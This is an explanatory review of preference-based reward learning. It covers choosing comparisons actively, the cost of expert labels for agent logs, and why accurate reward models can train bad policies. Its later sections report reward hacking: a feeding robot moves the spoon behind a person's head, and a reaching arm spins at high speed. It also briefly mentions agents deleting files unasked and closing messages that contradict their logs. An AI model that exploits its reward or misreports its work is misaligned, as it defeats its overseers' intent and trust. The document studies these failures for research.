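A weighted sum can express "faster is better" or "slower is better", but not "medium speed is best". Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, used a robot arm playing a kind of mini-golf to demonstrate this problem. The robot controlled the speed and angle of its shot, and each person secretly assigned points to eight targets. With speed and angle as the only features, a weighted sum always favours an extreme shot over one at a target in the middle. A designer could add the distance to every target as a feature, but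 would need to know in advance where the targets are.

The researchers used a *Gaussian process*, which is a belief about a whole function instead of a list of weights. It assumes that similar shots have similar rewards. When a person prefers one shot to another, the estimates for both change, along with those for shots like them. For any two shots, the belief supplies an expected reward for each and the uncertainty about the difference between them:

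$$\operatorname{Var}(R_1 - R_2) = \operatorname{Var}(R_1) + \operatorname{Var}(R_2) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(R_1, R_2)$$

Information gain can then be calculated directly from these figures. It is highest when the two rewards have similar expected values but their difference is very uncertain. The covariance matters because two rewards can each be uncertain even when it is clear which is higher. If each has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the variance of the difference is only 0.2.

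Ten people taught the robot with 15 queries for each type of reward. The Gaussian process then predicted 74% of their other choices, and the weighted sum predicted 62%. People also watched the shot that each reward rated highest, and on average they gave the Gaussian process's shot 6.9 out of 9 and the weighted sum's 3.4.

This approach still needs features, though it doesn't need a weighted sum of them. Someone has to decide which features matter, such as speed and angle, and the calculations become slow when there are many. Nobody has a short list of numbers that describes everything important in an agent's log.

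### Asking only about differences that change behaviour

Information gain treats all uncertainty about the reward as equally worth removing, but some of it doesn't affect what the robot does. Suppose a delivery robot that will only work indoors has to learn how much its owner wants it to avoid people and how much to avoid puddles. A clear query about puddles still gains 0.53 bits, as much as one about people.

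Ellis and colleagues designed a rule that ignores the puddles. The developer supplies a function $f(w, w')$ that measures how similarly two rewards behave where the robot will be used. The program then chooses the query after which two rewards drawn at random from the belief should be most alike:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{\text{answers } a} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[\, P(a \mid w)\, P(a \mid w')\, f(w,w') \,\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\, P(a \mid w) \,\big]}$$

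For the delivery robot, let $f$ be 0 if two rewards agree about avoiding people and −1 if they don't. At the start, two randomly drawn rewards disagree half the time. A clear query about puddles would leave that rate unchanged, so its score is −0.5. A clear query about people would lower the rate to 18%, so its score is −0.18.

Nils Wilde and colleagues (2020) proposed an earlier rule with the same aim. It finds the two plausible rewards that would be worst to confuse with each other and shows the labeller the best trajectory for each. This requires working out the best behaviour for any given reward, which can take a great deal of computation. Ellis and colleagues' rule only needs to compare rewards on a set of example trajectories.

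Ellis and colleagues also tested their rule on text, trying to learn what a person considers good writing from comments on a Reddit forum about pets' health and then apply it to a philosophy forum. With simulated labellers, the reward learned with their rule transferred better than the one learned with information gain. This kind of transfer is closer to what agent developers need, because they could ask about short, easy material and use the reward on long, difficult material. But the reward was a weighted sum of 11 measures, such as reading difficulty and offensiveness, and Ellis and colleagues left deep neural networks to future work.

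*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) applies a similar idea to choosing which rewards to label in a fixed set of recorded behaviour. It prioritises uncertainty about situations that good policies are likely to reach. For an agent that repairs software, this would mean using few labels on mistakes that no competent agent would make.

### What a language agent's reward model can supply

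All these rules need a belief about the reward, candidate behaviours to choose from, and enough computing power to score them. Language agents differ from the early robots in all three respects.

| Requirement | Robots with hand-chosen features | Language agents |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the reward | 1,000 samples of a few weights | Usually none, or several small networks attached to one large model |
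| Candidate behaviours | 500,000 pairs of random trajectories | Existing logs, or new continuations that the agent has to run |
| Cost of scoring | A short calculation on a few features | A large model has to read each candidate |

The belief is the hardest part to supply. Most language reward models give only a single score, as *RewardUQ* (2026) notes, and that isn't enough to distinguish the three queries in the table above. A prediction of 50% might mean that two answers are equally good, or that they clearly differ in a way the model hasn't yet learned to judge. *CoAct* (2026) describes a selection rule for language models that picks the pairs whose predicted preference is least certain. When used with only one model, such a rule has much the same weakness as volume removal.

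A program cannot keep a full belief over a large network's weights. For a reward model with 9 billion weights, just recording how the uncertainty about each weight relates to the rest would take a table of about 80 billion billion numbers. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) let the weights vary in only a small number of directions, which they find by watching how the weights move during ordinary training. The program keeps a belief about the position along those directions and updates it after every answer, without retraining the network. It can then draw as many reward models as it needs from this belief to calculate information gain. On simulated control tasks, this method predicted preferences at least as well as training several separate networks and was much faster. Zhou and Biyik did not test it on language models.

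For language, the usual shortcut is to share most of the network. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) attached several small networks to a language model with 9 billion weights. The large model processes each answer once, the small networks each score it, and their disagreement guides which answers to compare. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a similar design and draws candidate answers from 30 language models for variety. Both projects deal with answers to single prompts. Asghari and colleagues used simulated labellers to make the choices in their experiments. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), discussed in the next section, examines whether selection helps at all with modern language models.

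Representing a belief takes less computation when the small networks share a large model, but sharing also limits the uncertainty they can detect. If the large model's output doesn't reflect a contradiction between an agent's closing message and its log, none of the small networks can use that fact, and they may all produce the same inflated score. The selection rule would then skip the pairs that most need a person's attention.

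A chat model can write sixteen answers to a prompt in seconds, so candidates are easy to get. An agent has to run its tools, so each new continuation takes time, although five continuations from the same point give ten pairs. Lack of variety is a bigger problem. Biyik and colleagues note that a program can learn the right reward entirely from poor trajectories, as long as they cover the full range of features. A competent agent's attempts at a task may cover very little of that range. If the agent deletes a folder without asking in one run out of ten thousand, that behaviour will probably not be among the candidates, in which case no selection rule can choose it for a comparison.

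Even with a good belief and varied candidates, the rules depend on a model of the labeller, which assumes that a choice is easy when the rewards are far apart. This is reasonable for two clips of a car, but labellers often can't see the most important difference between two agent logs. Suppose the model assumes a labeller will choose correctly 90% of the time, but the true figure for a pair of long logs is 60%. The query is then worth 0.03 bits instead of 0.53, and the answer moves the program's belief to 90% when it should move it to 60%. Developers could reduce both errors by using pairs with known answers to measure how often labellers are right at each log length, then replacing the assumed rates with the measured ones.

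## Does choosing the comparisons save labels?

Choosing comparisons carefully can save many labels when a robot's reward has only a few unknown weights. The benefit is less reliable with neural reward models, and random pairs have often worked as well as selected ones in chat training. But nearly all of these experiments used labels that cost almost nothing. When an expert needs an hour to compare two agent logs, saving even a small share of the labels could make selection worthwhile.

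### Robots with a few weights to learn

The household robot from the previous section has to learn a person's ideal speed between 0 and 10 metres per second. If the person always picks the speed closer to their ideal, each answer shows whether the ideal is above or below the midpoint of the pair. Seven answers narrow the range to 0.08 metres per second if each pair splits the remaining range in half. With random midpoints, the same precision takes about 250 answers, because most questions are about speeds that earlier answers have already ruled out.

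This is the best case for active learning, with one unknown and a labeller who never makes a mistake. Real people find similar speeds hard to tell apart, so their answers become less reliable as the robot approaches the ideal speed, and active learning's advantage shrinks.

The early robot experiments were close to the best case for choosing comparisons. Biyik and colleagues tested batch selection on five simulated tasks whose rewards had between three and six weights. For each task, they drew 100 random sets of true weights and simulated a labeller who always chose the trajectory with higher reward. They allowed 60 queries on four tasks and 90 on the fifth, then measured how closely the learned weights aligned with the true ones.

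They also compared their batch method with random queries and with the older approach of building each query from scratch. Random queries use labels less efficiently but take almost no time to choose. The older approach did poorly on two of the tasks because its search over every possible movement failed to find good queries. It was also slower. In four minutes on a spacecraft-landing task, it could produce about three queries, while the batch method could produce about 70. If a labeller answers in a few seconds, the robot may therefore learn more per minute from mediocre questions that are ready immediately than from excellent ones that take a minute to compute.

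In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues compared two rules for choosing queries, information gain and volume removal. In simulations of four tasks, learning the reward took fewer answers with information gain. The researchers also had people answer 15 queries from each rule. In both tasks where they asked people which resulting robot behaviour they preferred, people favoured the one learned from the information-gain queries.

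Those people didn't answer any random queries, so their preferences can't show how many labels selection saved over choosing at random. Another result suggests that random queries are a stronger baseline than volume removal. Simulated labellers made slightly more mistakes on random queries than on information-gain queries, and many more on volume-removal queries. Two random trajectories usually differ a lot, so they tend to be easy to compare.

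### Selected queries can be about the wrong behaviour

Neural reward models gave less consistent results. Christiano and colleagues chose the comparisons on which three networks disagreed most. To test this rule, they replaced it with random selection and changed nothing else, using 700 simulated labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Random selection did better on some tasks. Human confusion can't explain this, because a program supplied the labels. Three networks are a very small sample, and they may disagree most about strange clips that have little to do with good performance.

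Lee and colleagues found more support for selecting comparisons in their 2021 B-Pref experiments. Choosing pairs whose answers the reward models disagreed on or couldn't predict generally worked better than choosing at random. Choosing pairs only to cover varied behaviour generally worked no better than random choice and made selection slower.

Selection can waste labels on behaviour that no longer matters. Programs that train robots often keep recordings from throughout training, so even once Hopper can run, many recordings still show it twitching and falling over. The reward models may disagree strongly about which of two falls is better, so the rule shows that pair to the labeller. The answer makes the reward model more accurate about falls but doesn't help Hopper run better. Xiao Hu and colleagues named this problem *query-policy misalignment* in 2023. Their main remedy, drawing queries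 only from recent trajectories, substantially reduced the feedback needed on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks.

Where the candidates come from can therefore matter as much as the rule that ranks them. If a tenth of the recordings show the current policy, only about 1% of random pairs will show it in both recordings. Pairs drawn at random from recent recordings could easily be more useful than pairs chosen cleverly from the full set. For a language agent, the equivalent mistake would be paying an expert to compare two logs full of errors that the latest version no longer makes.

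### Random pairs in chat training

The most direct test on language models gave a negative result. *Random Is Hard to Beat* compared random and selected pairs in online DPO, where a judge compares new answers that the model writes during training, so the candidates always came from the current policy or a very recent one. The researchers trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, be helpful or follow instructions. Each dataset had 10,000 examples, and the judges were three reward models of varying quality and three versions of GPT-5.

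Their selection rule first picked the prompts for which the model's output was most uncertain. From the answers to those prompts, it then picked the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model.

The win rate is how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. Random pairs gave a higher average win rate than selected pairs in 17 of 27 comparisons, though many of the gaps were smaller than the variation between training runs. Random pairs also did better in all six comparisons in which a version of GPT-5 supplied the labels. With the full GPT-5 as judge, the 7-billion-parameter model beat its starting point 54.7% of the time after training on random pairs, but training on selected pairs gave no improvement, with a win rate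 of 49.0%.

Selection sometimes kept training stable. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with one of the reward models, its average score on seven general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with random pairs and didn't fall with selected ones. The spread across the three random-pair runs was 16 points, about what one collapsed run and two healthy ones would produce. With another reward model, the score fell by 12.4 points with random pairs and 0.4 with selected ones. But selection didn't always prevent a collapse. When the weakest judge was used to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to follow instructions, the model's benchmark score fell by 9.4 points with selected pairs and rose by 1.1 with random ones.

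One cycle of choosing pairs and training on them also took about 20 times as long with selection (181 seconds instead of 9). The researchers concluded that selection isn't worth using by default, but they tested only one selection rule and left open whether the result holds for models ten or more times larger.

### Experiments in which selection helped

*CoAct* reports better results with far fewer labels. It trained two models on mathematics and physics problems in four rounds, collecting 300 labels in each. GPT-5 provided the labels and could see the correct answers. Its method also trains on pairs that the model labels for itself, so its main scores don't isolate the effect of selection. The fairest test compares random selection with a simpler rule that combines uncertainty about what the model will write with uncertainty about which answer is better.

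| Model and problems | Random, 1,200 labels | Combined rule, 1,200 labels | Labels the combined rule needed to match random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, school maths | 34.6% | 39.4% | 900 |
| Llama3-8B, competition maths | 12.1% | 13.1% | 1,200 |
| Llama3-8B, physics | 9.6% | 14.9% | 300 |
| Qwen3-4B, school maths | 93.6% | 94.6% | 900 |
| Qwen3-4B, competition maths | 70.9% | 70.2% | 900 |
| Qwen3-4B, physics | 44.1% | 52.5% | 600 |

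The last column gives the first round in which the combined rule reached random selection's final score. These figures are rough, because scores often moved by a point or more between rounds. On competition maths, for example, Qwen3-4B reached 71.7% after 900 labels and then scored lower. The saving of 900 labels for Llama3-8B on physics also overstates the benefit, because random selection had left the model below its untrained score for the first three rounds. The more convincing savings are a quarter of the labels for Llama3-8B on school maths and half for Qwen3-4B on physics.

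The project's own selection rule did less well when the researchers removed the self-labelled pairs and the extra questions the model wrote for itself. Without them, Llama3-8B scored 36.4% on school maths, 12.0% on competition maths and 13.5% on physics, which is better than random selection on two of the three and about equal on the other.

One part of that rule targets confident wrong answers. If the model gives the same answer in most of its attempts, an ordinary uncertainty rule will skip the question. *CoAct* also checks some of these questions, choosing the ones that look least like questions the model is known to have answered correctly. In the last round, 83% to 87% of the labels it collected this way corrected a mistake. Random checks of the same confident answers found far fewer mistakes.

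The language experiment closest to the early robot work is in Zhao and Jun's *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026). They kept a small language model fixed and trained only a weighted sum of its internal features, with about 2,300 weights. People had already compared the chat answers for an earlier dataset, and the program chose which of their labels to reveal, 50 at a time.

Their rule focuses on comparisons whose winner is still in doubt. For each pair, it estimates the difference in reward and a margin of error, then picks the pair with the highest

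$$\text{remaining doubt} = \text{margin of error} - |\text{estimated difference}|$$

A pair with an estimated difference of 3 and a margin of error of 2 already has a clear winner, and its score is −1. A pair with a difference of 0.1 and a margin of 1 has a score of 0.9, so the rule selects it first even though its margin of error is smaller.

The possible savings are large in theory. Suppose there are 100 separate preferences to learn, 99 of them with a strength of 1 and the last with a strength of 0.1. A rule that only tries to shrink the largest margin of error keeps asking about all 100 until it has settled the weakest. The number of answers it needs grows like 100 / 0.1², or 10,000. Zhao and Jun's rule drops each preference once it is clear, so its number grows like 100 + 1 / 0.1², or 200. (Both figures leave out constants and logarithms.)

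Over 50 runs on the human labels, reward models trained on comparisons chosen by Zhao and Jun's rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those trained on comparisons chosen at random or by four other rules. They were also better at picking the best of eight answers to a new prompt, as scored by two other reward models, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. Zhao and Jun didn't train a policy, so they didn't test whether a better reward model would lead to better behaviour.

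They also showed that a plausible rule can do much worse than random selection. In a synthetic test, the rule was to ask only about the pairs whose estimated difference was closest to zero. These hardest pairs were all alike, so the questions were nearly identical and the answers gave little information about anything else.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, selected prompts instead of pairs. They had a model write five answers to each prompt, and used an existing reward model $r$ to estimate how much the preferences between those answers varied:

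$$\text{preference variance} = \operatorname{Var}\big[\,\sigma\big(r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_j)\big)\,\big]$$

If all five answers are equally good, every predicted preference is 50% and the variance is zero. If each comparison has a clear winner, the predictions are close to 0% or 100% and the variance approaches its maximum of 0.25. Guo and colleagues proved that the DPO gradient for a prompt can't exceed a constant times the cube root of this variance, so prompts with variance near zero contribute little to DPO training.

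They then trained two models on either the highest-variance half of the prompts or a random half. Across two datasets, the high-variance half raised the length-corrected win rate on a chat benchmark by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points. In another experiment, training on the highest-variance tenth of the prompts gave a win rate of 37.0%, compared with 36.4% for the full dataset.

That last result doesn't show that choosing the comparisons saved 90% of the labels, because the researchers didn't test a random tenth. The model trained on everything had stopped improving about two-thirds of the way through, so a random tenth might have done nearly as well. The researchers describe the labels as human, but GPT-4 produced them. The method also needs a reward model that has already learned from many comparisons, which anyone starting on a new kind of task would have to collect first.

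Two 2024 projects with simulated labellers also support choosing the comparisons. One is Ellis and colleagues' test on Reddit forums, described in the previous section. In the other, Vikranth Dwaracherla and colleagues needed far fewer answers when they explicitly estimated a chat reward model's uncertainty than when they did not.

### Why the results differ

These experiments differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

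| Study | Labels | Labeller | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | Datasets of 10,000 examples | Reward models and GPT-5 | Random pairs ahead in 17 of 27 comparisons |
| *CoAct* | 1,200 | GPT-5 with the correct answers | Combined rule ahead in 5 of 6 |
| Zhao and Jun | Revealed 50 at a time | People, for an earlier dataset | Selection ahead |
| Guo and colleagues | Half of each dataset | A reward model | Selection ahead by 0.2 to 3.4 points |

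The number of labels probably explains part of the difference. A random sample of 300 comparisons may miss important kinds of question that a good selection rule can find, while a random sample of 10,000 will cover most of them.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* suggests that modern language models already know so much that they need only slight steering, which any reasonable set of pairs can provide. *CoAct* gives this some support. On school maths, the methods' final scores were within 1.3 points of each other with the stronger model, Qwen3-4B, but 9 points apart with the weaker one. However, Qwen3-4B started at 88% on school maths, so no method could gain much. On physics, where it started at 36%, the combined rule beat random selection by 8 points, a bigger lead than it had with the weaker model. The benefit of choosing pairs seems to depend on how much the model still has to learn about the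 task, and even a very capable model may have a lot to learn about a new task.

Another suggestion is that answers from the current policy are informative enough without selection. This fits the robot evidence on query-policy misalignment, since fresh answers avoid that problem automatically. It can't be the full explanation, because *CoAct* also used fresh answers in every round and selection still helped.

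The effect of the reward model's size is harder to assess because none of these studies varied the number of weights while keeping everything else the same. Six weights are much easier to learn than nine billion whether queries are selected or random, so that difference alone doesn't make selection less useful. But selection is harder with nine billion weights because a program can't tell which ones are still uncertain. Zhao and Jun could calculate a margin of error because they trained only the last layer.

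The selection rules may matter most. A useful pair is one where the labeller is sure of the answer and the model is not. Preference variance selects pairs the labeller would be sure about, using a reward model in place of the labeller, and *CoAct*'s combined rule selects pairs the model is unsure about. The rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* favours pairs with a large gap in implicit reward, which the policy is already most sure about.

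DPO learns little from such pairs unless the policy is wrong. As with the Bradley–Terry loss in the first section, the gradient is proportional to the probability given to the answer the labeller rejected. With no gap, that probability is 50%. With a gap of 3, it is about 5% if the labeller agrees with the policy and 95% if they don't. If the policy's confidence is justified, the labeller will agree 95% of the time, so the average is about 9%, less than a fifth of the 50% for a pair with no gap.

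Guo and colleagues also tested choosing the prompts with the largest gaps, as measured by a separate reward model. This worked barely better than choosing the prompts with the lowest preference variance, which should have been the least useful. Averaged over six experiments, the length-corrected win rate was 35.7% for the prompts with the highest variance, 34.6% for those with the largest gaps and 34.2% for those with the lowest variance.

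So *Random Is Hard to Beat* may have found only that one rule is weak, which is weaker evidence about active learning in general. This explanation is also uncertain, because that study and *CoAct* both credit their rules to the same 2024 paper by William Muldrew and colleagues but describe them differently, and the actual rules may be more alike than the descriptions. Running both rules on the same data would settle it.

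### When a label takes an expert an hour

Saving labels matters less when labels are cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that, for an Atari game, about 5,000 labels cost $36 and computing cost $25. Halving the labels would have saved only $18. The team concluded that further reductions in labelling would bring diminishing returns.

Agent comparisons can reverse this. Suppose a random label costs $c$ and selection adds $s$ to the cost of each label. If selection reduces the number of labels needed from $N$ to $(1-f)N$, the two approaches cost the same when

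$$Nc = (1-f)\,N\,(c+s), \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \frac{s}{c+s}$$

The selection cycle in *Random Is Hard to Beat* took an extra 172 seconds on an Nvidia H200, a processor built for AI. If renting one costs 4 dollars an hour, that adds 19 cents. Suppose, pessimistically, that a cycle supplies only one label, though it can supply many. Suppose also that an expert charges 100 dollars for an hour-long comparison and that each new agent run costs 5 dollars.

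| Kind of comparison | Cost of a random label | Extra cost of selection | Saving needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot or game clips, 2017 wages | $0.007 | $0.19 | 96% |
| Agent logs that already exist | $100 | $0.19 | 0.2% |
| Agent runs, five new ones instead of two | $110 | $15 | 12% |
| Agent runs, twenty new ones instead of two | $110 | $90 | 45% |

Computation that would be too expensive for labeling a clip at less than a cent adds little to the cost of an expert's hour. Agent logs are much longer than chat answers, so scoring them will cost more. But even if scoring cost a hundred times as much, selecting from existing logs would pay for itself with a saving of 16%.

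Producing candidates is the larger expense. Saving a quarter of the labels, as in *CoAct* on school maths, would justify running five continuations from the same point but not twenty new runs. Developers who train agents with reinforcement learning already run each task many times, so they have candidates without extra runs.

The calculation assumes that selected pairs are as easy to judge as random ones. If each selected pair takes the expert an hour and a quarter instead of an hour, selection has to save 20% of the labels before it saves any money, even if the computing is free. More mistakes would be a bigger problem than the extra time. In the simple two-hypothesis case from the previous section, an answer that is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits, and one that is right 80% of the time provides 0.28. If selecting harder pairs caused that drop in accuracy, learning the same amount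 would take nearly twice as many answers.

None of the experiments described here tested choosing the comparisons for agents that work for hundreds of steps, so we don't know how many labels it would save. It might save more than in chat, because two random stretches of an agent's log may both be routine, whereas two random answers to a prompt usually differ in ways that matter. If the stretches come from the end of a failed run, Li and colleagues' results suggest that both will nearly always fail.

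Developers could first test selection rules without experts, on tasks that a program can check. They could hide the results from the agent's reward model and let a simulated labeller reveal them one comparison at a time. Drawing all candidates from the current policy would keep differences in their age from being mistaken for an effect of the rule. Developers could then count how many labels it takes to train an equally good agent with random selection and with each rule. If a rule saved a quarter of the labels, a small trial with experts could check whether the pairs it chose took longer to read and how often the experts judged them correctly.

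## Why can an accurate reward model teach the wrong behaviour?

A reward model can train a bad policy even when well-chosen comparisons have made it better at predicting labellers' answers. Researchers usually measure its accuracy on *held-out* comparisons, which are left out of training but come from the same kind of recordings as the training data. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, including behaviour that rarely appears in those recordings. In three simulated robot tasks, policies trained with reward models that got 93% to 98% of held-out comparisons right succeeded only 1%, 10% and 60% of the time.

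### A brake light mistaken for a reason to brake

Researchers first studied this problem in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert's actions. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a neural network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict braking from the light without using the part of the image that shows pedestrians. This works on any recording of a human driver. But when the network drives, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so a network that brakes only when the light is on never starts braking.

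A network that never receives the dashboard image drives better, although it has less information. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game, where a policy that knew the car's recent path predicted held-out expert actions better than one that didn't, but had nearly twice as many collisions.

Preference learning can go wrong in the same way. *Causal confusion* occurs when a reward model relies on features that correlate with people's choices in the training data but don't cause them. *Reward misidentification* is a broader term for any case where a reward model does well on held-out comparisons but a policy trained on it scores poorly on the true reward.

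### Three robots with accurate reward models

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) was the first systematic study of both problems. In its main simulated tasks, a two-jointed arm had to reach a target, an assistive robot had to spoon food into a person's mouth, and a similar robot had to scratch an itch on a person's arm.

For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward, then replaced a share of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. This gave 324 trajectories ranging from skilled to useless. A simulated labeller compared all 52,326 possible pairs without error. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, then trained a policy on the reward model's scores for a million steps. They also trained policies on the true reward.

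| Task | Held-out comparisons correct | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reaching arm folded up and spun very fast. The scratching robot swung the last section of its arm in circles near the itch. Both reward models could recognise ordinary failures. The reaching model, for example, correctly scored a folded arm below a successful reach, but it scored a folded arm spinning at high speed above both.

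Most of the answers to the 52,326 comparisons follow from the others, because a complete ranking of the 324 trajectories takes only about 2,240 bits. All the trajectories came from one expert with varying amounts of noise. More comparisons of the same trajectories could not have trained the reward model to score behaviour missing from them.

### The spoon behind the head

In the feeding task, nearly every recorded spoon approached the mouth from the front. Let $d$ be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. Part of the true reward is a penalty for distance, $-|d|$. The learned reward instead rose steadily with $d$ itself. Leaving out the rest of the reward, the two compare like this:

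| Spoon position | True reward, $-\lvert d\rvert$ | Learned reward, $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind | −10 | 10 |
| 30 cm behind | −30 | 30 |

"Move forward" and "get closer to the mouth" rank any two spoon positions in front of the face the same way. The rankings differ only once the spoon is behind the face, where the learned reward keeps rising. Reinforcement learning therefore taught the robot to move the spoon towards the head and even past it.

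A few recordings of spoons behind the head would hardly have changed the measured accuracy. If the spoon went behind the head in 1% of trajectories, about 2% of random pairs would include such a trajectory. A reward model could get all of those pairs wrong and still be 98% accurate.

### Ruling out overfitting and failed policy training

These reward models did about as well on new comparisons as on their training data, so they hadn't just memorised it. The feeding model got 98.7% of its training comparisons right and 97.6% of the held-out ones. The reaching model did slightly better on held-out comparisons than on its training data.

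Reinforcement learning can also fail to find behaviour that scores well, even with a good reward. To check for this, Tien and colleagues scored each policy by both the learned reward and the true reward. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 by the learned reward and −27 by the true reward. The policy trained on the true reward scored 124 and 129, respectively. Reinforcement learning had therefore worked, since it found behaviour that scored far higher by the learned reward than successful feeding did. The same was true of the other two tasks.

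More data helped with feeding but not much with reaching or scratching. Success at feeding rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. Success at reaching went from 4% to 5% and then 10%, and scratching never got above 1%.

### Inputs that should have made no difference

The true reward for reaching depends on the distance to the target and the force of the motors. The reward model also received the joint angles and speeds and the target's coordinates. The true reward uses none of these directly, but they made up eight of the model's 13 inputs.

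To see how the reward model used each input, the team drew *saliency maps*. A saliency map shows how much the score would change at each step if one input rose slightly:

$$\text{saliency of input } i = \frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial x_i}$$

The learned reward $\hat r$ rose only slightly with joint speed, because fast movement had been slightly more common in high-reward situations. But a small slope can add a lot to the score if the input changes enough. Suppose each extra unit of speed adds 0.1. If recorded speeds vary by 2 units, speed can change the score by only 0.2, and other inputs will determine most comparisons. But if an arm spins 100 units faster, its score rises by 10.

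Removing the unnecessary inputs greatly improved the reaching policy, and each one left in made it worse. Removing them didn't help with feeding, where the true reward does depend on the distance between spoon and mouth. The feeding model had the right input but used it incorrectly. Its saliency map shows a nearly constant slope, whereas the slope of a correct reward would change sign as the spoon passed the mouth.

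### Larger networks and imperfect labels

Larger reward models did not reliably improve performance. Performance rose steadily with network size only on the feeding task with the full set of comparisons. On the reaching task with the full set, it rose at first and then fell below that of the smallest network.

Tien and colleagues also tried simulated labellers with the kinds of flaws Lee and colleagues proposed in 2021. The one that made more errors on close choices got about 3% of the labels wrong. The reward models' accuracy on held-out data stayed high, but the policies did much worse. In one case, a reward model with 99.5% accuracy taught worse behaviour than one with 98.5%. Adding more comparisons from this labeller also seemed to make the results worse, although the share of errors hardly changed.

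Policies also did far worse with the labeller that skips a pair when both options are poor, even though skipping had caused little trouble in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Skipping removes the comparisons that show which of two bad behaviours is worse. The results probably differ because Lee and colleagues' robots could make up for this with new comparisons during training, while this reward model learned from a fixed set.

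### Causes the reward model could not see

The next experiment began with a version of the feeding task in which the robot succeeded 97% of the time using the learned reward. Success dropped to 4% when the reward model no longer received information about how much food had reached the mouth or fallen on the floor. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

The robot could do the task without this information, since a policy that also couldn't observe the food succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward. In the false grasp described earlier, the labeller lacked the information needed to judge, but here the labeller had it and the reward model didn't. The same could happen if people judged an agent's whole log but its reward model received only the final message.

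Scratching failed for another reason. To scratch, the tool has to touch the itch, move far enough from its last point of contact, and press no harder than a set limit. The reward model received all the measurements needed to detect this, including those from the previous step. It still didn't learn to recognise scratching, even with more data, larger networks, perfect labels and no unnecessary inputs. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added one input indicating whether the robot had just scratched.

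Tien and colleagues suspect that the network learned simple correlations that involve a few inputs and hold throughout a trajectory, and that these kept it from learning a rule that combines several inputs and applies only at certain moments. The saliency map fits this explanation, because each input had much the same effect at every step.

### How far a learned reward is from the true one

In simulation, researchers can also compare the learned reward with the true one directly. A simple comparison of the numbers would be misleading, because different rewards can lead to the same best behaviour. Doubling every reward changes nothing, for example. Neither does *potential shaping*, which gives each situation $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$ and rewards the agent for moving to situations with higher values:

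$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is the weight given to later rewards. The agent loses on leaving a situation what it gained by entering it, so over a long run the additions cancel, except for an amount set by where the agent started. If each action has only one possible result, the advantages discussed earlier differ from the true reward in just this way.

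Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed the *EPIC distance* to ignore both kinds of change. It first puts each reward into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Capital letters stand for randomly drawn situations and actions. If shaping makes it more rewarding to enter $s'$, it makes it equally less rewarding to leave, so adding the average reward for leaving $s'$ cancels the effect. The next step is to calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a set of transitions (moves from one situation to the next):

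$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. It depends on the transitions used, so Tien and colleagues calculated it twice, once on the reward model's training data and once on the behaviour from policy training.

| Reward model | Distance from the true reward on its own training data | Distance during policy training |
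|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Feeding, perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Feeding, some wrong labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Feeding, food visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Feeding, food hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

The larger network looked better than the smaller one on the training data, but during policy training its scores barely correlated with the true reward. The model with wrong labels also looked better on the training data and did worse afterwards. The training data showed which model was worse only in the case of the hidden food. Held-out accuracy has the same weakness, because held-out comparisons come from the same kind of data.

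Gleave and colleagues proved a bound that shows why the choice of data matters so much. The true reward lost by following the best policy for the learned reward is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the typical size of the true reward. $K$ is at least the largest ratio between how often a transition occurs under the best policy for either reward and how often it occurs in the data. If a policy makes a move 1,000 times as often as the data does, $K$ is at least 1,000. If the move never occurs in the data, there is no finite $K$ and the bound promises nothing.

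They also designed a reward called Mirage to make such measurements misleading. In a simple maze, it equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

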